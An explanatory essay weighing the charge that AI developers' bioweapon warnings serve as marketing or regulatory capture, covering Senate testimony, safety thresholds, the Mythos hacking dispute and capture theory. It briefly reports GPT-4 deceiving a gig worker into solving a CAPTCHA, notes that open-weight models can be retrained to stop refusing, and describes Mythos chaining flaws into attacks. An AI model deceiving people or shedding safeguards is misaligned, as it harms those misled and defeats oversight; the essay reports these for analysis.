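# The charge that AI companies' bioweapon warnings are marketing and regulatory capture

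## What AI companies have said about biological weapons

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, including a good deal of biology. They can explain a laboratory protocol, suggest why an experiment failed and help design a vaccine. Much of the same knowledge would also help someone trying to make a pathogen. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable models (chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) have warned that their products may soon help people build biological weapons, and some have cited this risk in asking governments for rules.

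Critics make two charges against these warnings. The marketing charge is that companies call their models dangerous to convince customers, investors and governments that the models are powerful. The capture charge is that the warnings build support for rules that large companies can comply with but smaller or more open competitors cannot. Either charge could be true without the other. A company could exaggerate the danger to impress investors while lobbying against every bill, or it could profit from a licensing law without having exaggerated anything. Proving either charge would not show that the warnings are false, because a company can benefit from a warning that is true.

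### Terms

Uplift is how much better people do at a biological task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. If one amateur in ten can rebuild a gearbox from a manual, and two in ten can do it with a mechanic on the phone, the mechanic has doubled the success rate, but eight in ten still fail. One of the best-known claims about uplift, discussed below, is a multiple, which is hard to interpret without its starting point.

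Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what search engines, textbooks and existing models make possible. For example, kitchen knives can kill, but if ten shops in a town already sell them, an eleventh barely changes the number of stabbings.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report tests of its abilities and risks. As with the leaflet in a box of medicine, the company that makes the product writes it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long. The biological tests are near the front, and the scores on coding, finance and legal work are towards the back.

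Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation to benefit itself at the public's expense. For example, an association of hairdressers might persuade a state to require a thousand hours of schooling from anyone who braids hair for money. The stated reason is hygiene, which may even improve, but the rule also removes the established salons' cheapest competitors.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, anyone can download, run and alter. A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers. The developer can train it to refuse certain requests, use a second program, called a classifier, to check each question and answer and block the worst, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without a classifier or an account, and can retrain it until it stops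 refusing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts leading developers, who can build in guardrails, with people operating outside any regulatory regime, who can adapt open models to evade them.

Open-weight models are central to the dispute. If a model really can help someone make a biological weapon, no later safeguard can undo the publication of its weights. But makers of open-weight models could not comply with a law that required them to enforce safeguards, and the companies giving the warnings mostly sell hosted models.

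### Two Senate hearings in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee and suggested that the government might license and test AI models above some threshold of capability. Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities he had in mind. Altman first asked to send an answer later. When Ossoff pressed him, he named the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to "help create novel biological agents". He said the second would be "a great threshold" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

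Altman's remark is a weak example of a bioweapon warning, though people often count it as one. He was improvising an example of where a law might start to apply, and he made no claim about any existing or imminent model. He also said more than once that the rules should burden OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, without slowing down start-ups or open-source projects. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, spoke next. He agreed with Altman and added another "obvious peril", regulatory capture, in which the burden grows so heavy that "only the big players can do it". The capture charge therefore dates from the same hearing as the call for licensing.

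Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a far more specific claim to the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether current AI systems could supply that knowledge, and found that they could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that, without appropriate guardrails, there was "a substantial risk" that AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years. That would greatly widen the range of people technically able to carry out a large attack.

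The time frame therefore ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Amodei derived it from the general pace of AI progress. He said that the number of chips used to train a model grew two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that the efficiency of training algorithms doubled every year. Together, those figures imply growth of roughly six- to twentyfold a year. But they only describe computing, and the step from more computing to a working weapon was a judgment. In his testimony, Amodei described the biological study only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. There are good reasons not to publish such a study, but withholding the details left outsiders with very little to check.

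Amodei also hedged less in his spoken testimony than in his written text. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him making the statement about the missing pieces without the condition about guardrails, then calling the prospect "a grave threat to U.S. national security". The written text used similarly strong language in its introduction, so the two versions differed more in emphasis than in content.

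Amodei asked for more than Altman had. He said new models should have to pass safety tests before release, with priority given to biological and other national security risks, and accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. He also named open-source models, if they became powerful enough, as one way bad actors could get around responsible companies' precautions.

The two chief executives took different positions after that. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate hearing that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier proposal for a federal licensing agency. The next month, OpenAI's warnings about biology became more pointed. Anyone arguing that the company warns in order to get regulation has to explain that sequence.

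### Safety thresholds and the decisions of 2025

By then, Anthropic had written its warnings into its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI had written its own into its Preparedness Framework. Both policies contain safety thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines a model as having "High" biological capability if it could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. The company promises not to release such a model until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risk, which can mean delaying the launch, restricting who may use the model or turning features off. An internal advisory group assesses the safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees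 the decision. Anthropic's policy is similar, but it requires stronger safeguards both when a model reaches the threshold and when the company has not yet established that the model is sufficiently far below it.

These commitments are real in that they take work and can delay a product, but the company controls their wording. Anthropic revised its threshold definitions in an August 2026 risk report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the threshold for novel biological weapons now covers only models that substitute for scarce human experts, leaving out other ways a model might help. He wrote that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally, and that he expects a developer to move a threshold if its model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

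Anthropic first applied its stronger AI Safety Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They combine tighter security against theft of the model's weights with classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required these safeguards. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not, and said it could remove them from Opus 4 if they proved unnecessary there too.

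The announcement also set a baseline for what counted as harmful help. The safeguards target long, end-to-end assistance that is "additive to what is already possible without large language models", and don't try to hide single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. This baseline is close to marginal risk, but it compares Anthropic's model with a world that has no language models. If a competitor's model already gave the same help, a model could add a lot on Anthropic's measure and nothing on the stricter marginal-risk measure.

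OpenAI followed within weeks, announcing on 18 June 2025 that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level. It conceded that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. One of its executives told Axios that the safeguards would need "near perfection" (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). In July the company released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Much of the later argument depends on this sentence. OpenAI used almost the same wording for the main reasoning model in its GPT-5 series.

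To say that a model is dangerous, a developer needs evidence that people do better with it at something that matters for a weapon, but to say that it cannot rule out danger, it needs only to find that the tests it had relied on are no longer enough to show the model is safe. That is roughly what happened with Opus 4. Anthropic later described the decision again as precautionary and attributed it to the model's improving results on the company's evaluations.

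The weaker statement is more honest when the evidence is poor. It is also almost impossible for outsiders to disprove, because a critic would have to prove that a model is harmless. A developer with bad tests can make the statement as easily as one with good tests.

News coverage sometimes presented a possible risk as a definite one. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) left out the uncertainty, although the article's first line said OpenAI had warned only that the model "might" raise the risk. A member of OpenAI's staff was more careful, telling Fortune (2025) that the company "can't say for sure" that the model would enable a novice to cause biological harm, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

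### The warnings of 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling biology "by far the area I'm most worried about". He argued that the people able to make a pathogen are mostly highly trained, with careers and a lot to lose, while the people who would like to kill at random mostly lack the skill. In his view, a model would remove that protection if it could coach an average person through the process over weeks or months, much as technical support coaches someone through a computer fault. He would bet against attacks happening as soon as they became possible, but he feared the odds would add up across millions of people and several years.

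In the essay, Amodei makes two claims that go beyond anything in the 2025 announcements. He writes that Anthropic's measurements as of mid-2025 showed that models might already be giving substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He also writes that, without safeguards, models were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process of producing a weapon. He gives no base rate for the doubling or tripling, so readers cannot tell how large the absolute increase would be.

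Amodei also wrote that these measurements led Anthropic to decide that Opus 4 "needed" to be released with the stronger protections. In May 2025 the company had said it did not know whether the model required them. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic's policy requires the protections when there is doubt. But most readers will take "needed" to mean that Anthropic had found the model dangerous, a finding the company expressly declined to make in its earlier statement.

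On 4 June 2026, Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta joined scores of scientists and security experts in an open letter to legislators, the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter was the broadest statement of the year and among the most cautious. It calls the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and says there is "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode. It asks for rules on a different industry, under which companies that sell synthetic DNA, and manufacturers of the machines that make it, would have to check orders and customers and keep records. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reported the letter under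 a headline saying that AI "is making it too easy" to create bioweapons, which the letter does not say. On the same day, OpenAI published its own plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which opens by introducing GPT-Rosalind, the company's model for biological research, and then discusses the misuse of such capabilities.

Five days later, Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went on general release with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic now used two biological thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It treated the model as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2, though it called the latter "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards Mythos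 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is a direct claim about what the model can do, without the qualifier "cannot rule out". However, it describes the model without safeguards, and the version most customers could buy had them.

Anthropic's wording became firmer again on 1 September 2026, in the system card for Mythos 5.1. In the June card, the company had "treated" the earlier model as having CB-1 capabilities. It now judged that the newer model had them, meaning that it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". An outside review by MCNAIR found that the CB-2 judgment rested mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts worked with the models, and the models fell short on strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical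 advice.

Executives say much the same in private. In July 2026 Axios reported that almost every AI leader names a killer pathogen when its writers ask privately about their worst fear. These leaders were still talking to journalists, so the report is modest evidence of sincerity, and Axios itself called the scenario plausible but not likely. OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*, a summary of a newspaper investigation, reported that by September Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all expanding their biological testing and access controls. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, said this is difficult because the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. The same month Anthropic published a report on users' attempts to misuse its models for biology, whereas its earlier statements in this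 record were about what a model might do.

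## The charge that the warnings advertise the models

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported*, covered Anthropic's September report on misuse for the Associated Press and mentioned in passing that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn. She drew no conclusion from the timing, but critics who make the marketing charge do. They argue that a warning about an AI model is also a claim about how good the model is, and that a company with shares to sell has every reason to make such claims.

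*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the charge without accusing anyone of lying. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and had written that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replied that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, "intentional or not". On this account, a sincere warning sells the product as well as a cynical one, and perhaps better. He argued that companies with such high valuations need to be selling something unprecedented, and asked "what could be more powerful than an extinction-level technology?"

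### How a warning could sell a model

According to the charge, a warning advertises a model because readers infer that a dangerous model must be a capable one. A model that could coach an amateur through making a pathogen would have to know a great deal of biology and explain it patiently, and a drug company would pay for both. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the charge but summarises it well as the idea that a system clever enough to wipe out humanity should have no trouble with a company's routine work. A warning may even be more convincing than a boast, because readers discount a company's praise of its own product, whereas an admission that the product is dangerous sounds like something the company would rather not say.

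Journalists then spread the claim to a huge audience for free. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, recounts that the columnist Thomas Friedman set aside the war with Iran to tell New York Times readers about a "stunning advance". In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) called the announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and said it had worked, because reporters were "breathlessly repeating" the company's talking points. That September, Bode (2026) complained in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the industry had "convinced the press to hyperventilate" over doomsday claims with almost no basis.

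Stories about what AI models have done tend to lose details when they are retold. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 described how the model got a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites, by pretending to have poor eyesight. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), the card left out the testers' prompts and interventions, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari later repeated the story in nearly the same form. The magazine suggests that such stories are "the best advertising money can’t buy". Sometimes other people exaggerate what a model did without the company's involvement. In 2026 a claim spread online that an AI had hacked the US National Security Agency. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traced it to a senator's remark about an exercise in which the agency had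 used Mythos to probe its own classified networks.

In the last step of the argument, the people a company most needs draw the conclusion that suits the company. Customers expect a model that frightens its maker to be good at ordinary work, and investors see what their money is paying for. Recruits hear that the technology is momentous and should be built by conscientious people. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour sees that reasoning in OpenAI's founding, when fear of what AI might do was part of the case for creating a competitor to DeepMind. Defence officials want a dangerous tool before an adversary has it, and the NSA exercise suggests that at least one agency took Mythos seriously.

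This step is the least secure, because the same people can draw other conclusions. In August 2026, Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI and called this a big problem, but he denied that leaders' warnings were the main cause and blamed a decades-old distrust of companies and governments (quoted in Willison, 2026). Officials may also restrict a model they think is dangerous. The Trump administration cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos for a time in 2026, which, Straight Arrow reported, shut out even Britain's AI Security Institute. Any estimate of what the warnings earn has to subtract losses like these.

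### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a product's sales claims and "both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, someone who campaigns against a slimming pill because it melts fat too quickly has accepted the manufacturer's claim that the pill melts fat, and spreads that claim to people who never saw the advertisement.

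Vinsel mainly had in mind academics and journalists who took technology companies' sales talk at face value and then worried about it. Seymour's Jacobin essay extends the term to the companies' own staff, who now both sell the technology and criticize it. Seymour does not doubt that they believe what they say.

The idea helps a reader notice a claim that nobody has checked, but it cannot show whether the claim is true. If the pill melts fat at a dangerous rate, the campaigner is right, whatever happens to sales.

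### What critics think the companies are doing

Some critics see the warnings as a deliberate choice. The computer scientist Cal Newport accuses the leading labs of "doom trolling". His *Dear AI Companies* asks them to behave like normal consumer companies by explaining the benefits of their tools, justifying the costs and affirming that they do not intend to cause existential damage. A company can easily promise that it intends no harm, but the dispute is over whether it can promise that no harm will follow. Newport assumes it can, because he is sure that useful AI products need not carry such a risk. The suspicion that the warnings serve as advertising crosses political lines. 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke* observed that many of the industry's most vocal critics would agree with David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, that talk of danger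 makes AI companies seem more valuable and powerful.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thinks the warnings distract people from harm the companies are already doing. In remarks to the BBC, reproduced in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she called them part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She paraphrased the companies as telling the public to ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, and to worry instead about stopping the one bad system that destroys humanity. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She says that from its first safety policy the company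 focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that today's chatbots do, such as through everyday errors. She also says it used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

The argument that the warnings distract from other harms would need evidence that people who hear about catastrophes care less about pollution or labour conditions. Bender and Khlaaf give none in their remarks. The argument also fits warnings about extinction better than warnings about bioweapons. Someone who uses this year's chatbot to work on a pathogen is misusing a product already on sale, which is closer to fraud or malware than to a future superintelligence.

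The philosopher Shannon Vallor, of the University of Edinburgh, is concerned that when a danger seems almost beyond human understanding, people feel powerless and start to see the companies that built the system as their only possible protectors. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reports a narrower version, in which Anthropic presents itself as the one AI company that people can trust, unlike OpenAI and xAI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes talk of danger as an old sales tactic that "helps keep regulators at bay". This is in tension with the capture charge, in which the companies want regulation. A company might want strict rules for its rivals and freedom for itself, but a critic who makes both accusations should say which rules would have that effect.

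Hardly any of these arguments are about biology. Serazio, Seymour, Newport, Bender and Vallor were discussing extinction or AI danger in general, and Schneier was discussing hacking. Seymour mentions bioweapons laboratories only as something a rogue AI might take over. His main technical objection is that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. But a bioweapon warning doesn't depend on the model having goals, because the person asking the questions supplies them.

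Khlaaf comes closest to a charge about weapons, though she is writing about nuclear ones. Anthropic has built a filter to stop Claude from helping anyone make a nuclear bomb, and in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear* she calls the promise behind it "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the filter has nothing to catch. This argument is weaker for biology because governments classify bomb designs, while virologists publish most of their work in journals, where AI developers can collect it.

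### The precedent of GPT-2

Critics who say AI companies have made similar warnings before often cite GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory with no commercial product, announced a language model that wrote unusually fluent paragraphs. It withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Headline writers called the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI published a small version immediately and larger ones in May and August. That summer, two recent graduates of Brown University built and released their own copy. In November OpenAI published the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

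The GPT-2 episode gives the charge some support. A model that now looks primitive received worldwide coverage, largely because OpenAI would not release it. The next month OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested a billion dollars. That sequence alone doesn't show that the warning helped. Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, so he figures in both cases that critics cite.

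GPT-2 is weaker evidence that OpenAI raised a false alarm. The company presented the staged release as an experiment in how to publish such models, and said it was not sure the decision was right. The harms it listed were modest compared with those in later warnings, and people did eventually use more capable models for spam and impersonation. Still, OpenAI warned early and on little evidence, and suffered no obvious consequences for doing so.

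### The dispute over Claude Mythos

The second case is more recent and much better documented. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) lists the anecdotes that came with the announcement. Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, one of them 27 years old, and had turned a set of flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks.

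Altman called this "fear-based marketing". He may have been right, but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI sold a competing model and had its own AI tool for finding security flaws. OpenAI had also withheld GPT-2 on similar grounds and issued its own warnings about biology in 2025. Two months after the Mythos announcement, Altman signed the open letter on synthetic DNA alongside Amodei.

Khlaaf's objections were more useful because people could test them. In comments that the AI Now Institute collects on its website, she noted that Anthropic had given neither a comparison with existing automated security tools nor a false-positive rate, which would show how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. Without those numbers, an outsider can't tell whether the model is good at finding flaws or just flags too many. She also objected that Anthropic could present the restricted release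 as a public service even though the restriction kept independent experts from checking the company's claims. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus recommended her analysis and bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say".

Other security specialists doubted that the ability was new or that it mattered much. Schneier (2026) said in an interview that month, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, that many smaller models were just as capable. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that his profession had "never had a problem finding vulnerabilities" and already had a backlog of them to fix. Anthropic itself reported that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched.

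Outside results then came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, which tested the model on hacking exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. In May, ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber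 capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version had finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10.

The makers of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, got a much less impressive result. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by lead developer Daniel Stenberg, describes a Mythos scan he received of 178,000 lines of code, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of examination, his team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing". He added that he could speak only for curl, and that AI tools in general now find security flaws far better than older kinds of tools do.

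Stenberg supplied part of what Khlaaf asked for, though on a tiny sample. Four of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos reported in curl failed inspection, but the same scan described about twenty lesser bugs with hardly any false alarms. He could also compare Mythos with other AI tools, which had led to between two and three hundred fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. The comparison is unfair to Mythos, as he partly acknowledged, because the earlier tools had already found the easy bugs. Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* makes the same point. The results for Firefox were different. Gwern's *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory* lists an account of the browser's developers using Mythos, with the note that April brought more security bugs than the previous 15 months combined.

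The curl scan also did not test the ability that had worried Anthropic most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for the company in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Mythos could turn flaws into working attacks and link those into a complete break-in. *Mythos*, by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, agrees that this was the model's biggest advance. It also applies Khlaaf's question to the sceptics. Several vendors had shown cheaper models the faulty code and announced that these found the flaw too, but this means little unless the vendors also report how often the models flag sound code.

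By the end of May it was no longer reasonable to call Mythos mere marketing. The British institute described it as "a step up" in a field that was already improving fast, which is less than the "step-change" Anthropic claims but more than Schneier had accepted. The critics were right that the announcement brought Anthropic enormous publicity and came with too little evidence for outsiders to check. In June the company made Fable 5, a successor with extra safeguards, generally available. Two months is a short time to keep a model off the market because of its dangers, but Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to give defenders time to repair their software.

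### From software to biology

People could settle much of the argument over Mythos because software flaws are easy to check. A programmer can run an attack on a spare machine and see whether it works. Stenberg's team needed a few hours to check. A full test of a bioweapon claim would require someone to make the weapon, so researchers grade written plans or set tasks that resemble parts of the work, and estimate the rest. Anthropic concedes in its system card for Mythos Preview that real-world risk depends on factors such as hands-on laboratory skill and access to materials, which "remain difficult to quantify". The company finds it "hard to be confident" whether a model passes even its lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons.

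Secrecy also lasts longer in biology. Once a company has repaired a software flaw, the people who found it can publish the details, and everyone can see whether the alarm was justified. Instructions for making a pathogen never become safe to publish. Khlaaf's complaint that Anthropic keeps evidence from independent experts therefore has more force in biology, though the company also has a better excuse there. It could also take much longer to learn from events whether a warning was exaggerated or accurate. Criminals attack computer networks every day, so a new hacking ability soon leaves traces, but biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would prove little.

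Lindner's objection applies to biology better than most. He said that security teams already knew of more flaws than they could fix, so finding them faster changed little. Similarly, would-be attackers may lack hands-on skill and materials more than they lack knowledge. If so, a very knowledgeable model would add less danger than one would expect from its test scores. Uplift trials are meant to measure this.

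Warnings are a less effective sales pitch in biology than in cybersecurity. Project Glasswing's partners wanted the skill that made Mythos dangerous, because both attacking a program and repairing it start with finding a flaw. Vaccine makers likewise want a model that understands viruses, but developers block the most alarming part of that knowledge, and the blocks also restrict legitimate work. Ortutay reported that Anthropic's latest safeguards restrict biological research that could also be used to make weapons. The warnings are therefore a weak advertisement to biologists whose questions the safeguards block.

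Anthropic also passed up an obvious chance to use biology to frighten people into buying when the world's press was reading its Mythos announcement. It wrote in the system card that its safeguards made the catastrophic risk from known biological and chemical weapons "very low but not negligible". It expected the risk from novel ones to stay low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it released the model to everyone. Anthropic added in a footnote that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. A critic can answer that a launch needs only one alarming claim, and that the system card contained another, since Anthropic wrote there that it found it "alarming" that the world seemed on track to develop superhuman systems without stronger ways of keeping them safe.

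## The charge that the warnings help large companies through regulation

The capture charge is that a warning can make a company money, even if it wins no customers, by helping to pass a law that the company's competitors cannot afford to obey. The economic theory behind the charge is much older than the AI industry.

### Why an industry might want regulation

In 1971 the Chicago economist Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. This contradicts the common assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public from them. His article has become closely identified with the idea of "regulatory capture", although *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, points out that he never used the phrase.

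Stigler argued that an industry with political power would seek restrictions rather than cash because a subsidy attracts new firms until little remains for each, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gains with existing firms. Quotas on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and he thought the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if it had not had to share the money with every new refiner. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

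Industries also use the state against substitutes, as when butter producers try to suppress margarine. In the early 1930s American railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and they helped write state limits on truck weights. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. A truck wears out the road equally in both cases, so concern for the roads does not explain the difference. In the AI market, open-weight models are a substitute for hosted products, because anyone can run them without paying the company that sells the hosted product.

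A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose safety testing costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but all of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 million. If the small company closes and its customers switch to the large one, the large one may gain more than it spent on testing.

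A rule can favour large companies even if nobody designed it to, and it may still be a good rule. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises two examples from Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory. US law requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and large firms can afford this far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its costs drove many smaller banks out of the business.

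Stigler's theory supports critics of AI companies less than it first appears to, because he also argued that small firms get more out of politics than their market share would suggest. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. If AI legislation followed the same pattern, it would include exemptions for start-ups, which Altman proposed in 2023.

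### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the 1970s, the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government and found that some companies were afraid he would get rid of the rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which he published in 1983 while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day.

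Sixteen years later, Yandle stated the theory more exactly in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Social regulation lasts when both groups demand it. The Baptists supply a public reason that politicians can repeat, the bootleggers supply money, and neither is enough alone. He added that bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its purpose. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, for example, but not a ban on drinking it.

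Yandle's best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive equipment called scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. So did groups tied to high-sulphur eastern coal, because it gave power companies less reason to switch to cleaner western coal. Yandle treats certain kinds of rules as clues that bootleggers are involved, including those that prescribe a particular technology and those that are stricter for newcomers than for existing producers.

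In this model the Baptists are sincere, and they may be right about alcohol. Evidence that Amodei or his colleagues sincerely fear a biological attack therefore does not refute the capture charge. One company can also contain both roles. Its safety researchers may want a law because they are frightened, while its lobbyists prefer whichever version of the bill its rivals would find hardest to obey. Yandle noticed something similar after the Kyoto climate agreement of 1997, when American corn growers, whom he described as bootleggers "in Baptist costumes", defended their ethanol subsidy as a remedy for global warming.

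The model is weak because it fits almost any law, since nearly every law has some supporters who mean well and others who profit. Yandle's point about details is more useful because it can be tested in a particular case. If AI companies are behaving like bootleggers, they should favour provisions that burden newcomers and resist provisions that would protect the public equally well without that burden.

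### What it takes to prove capture

Critics usually offer much less evidence than a finding of capture requires. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that the claim could be shown to be wrong. They also have to show that policy moved away from that standard in the industry's favour, and that the industry intended this and did something that plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

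A company's motive to seek favourable regulation is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove regulatory capture. Benefiting from a rule does not prove it either, since the company may have been lucky, or the rule may serve the public and help the company as a by-product.

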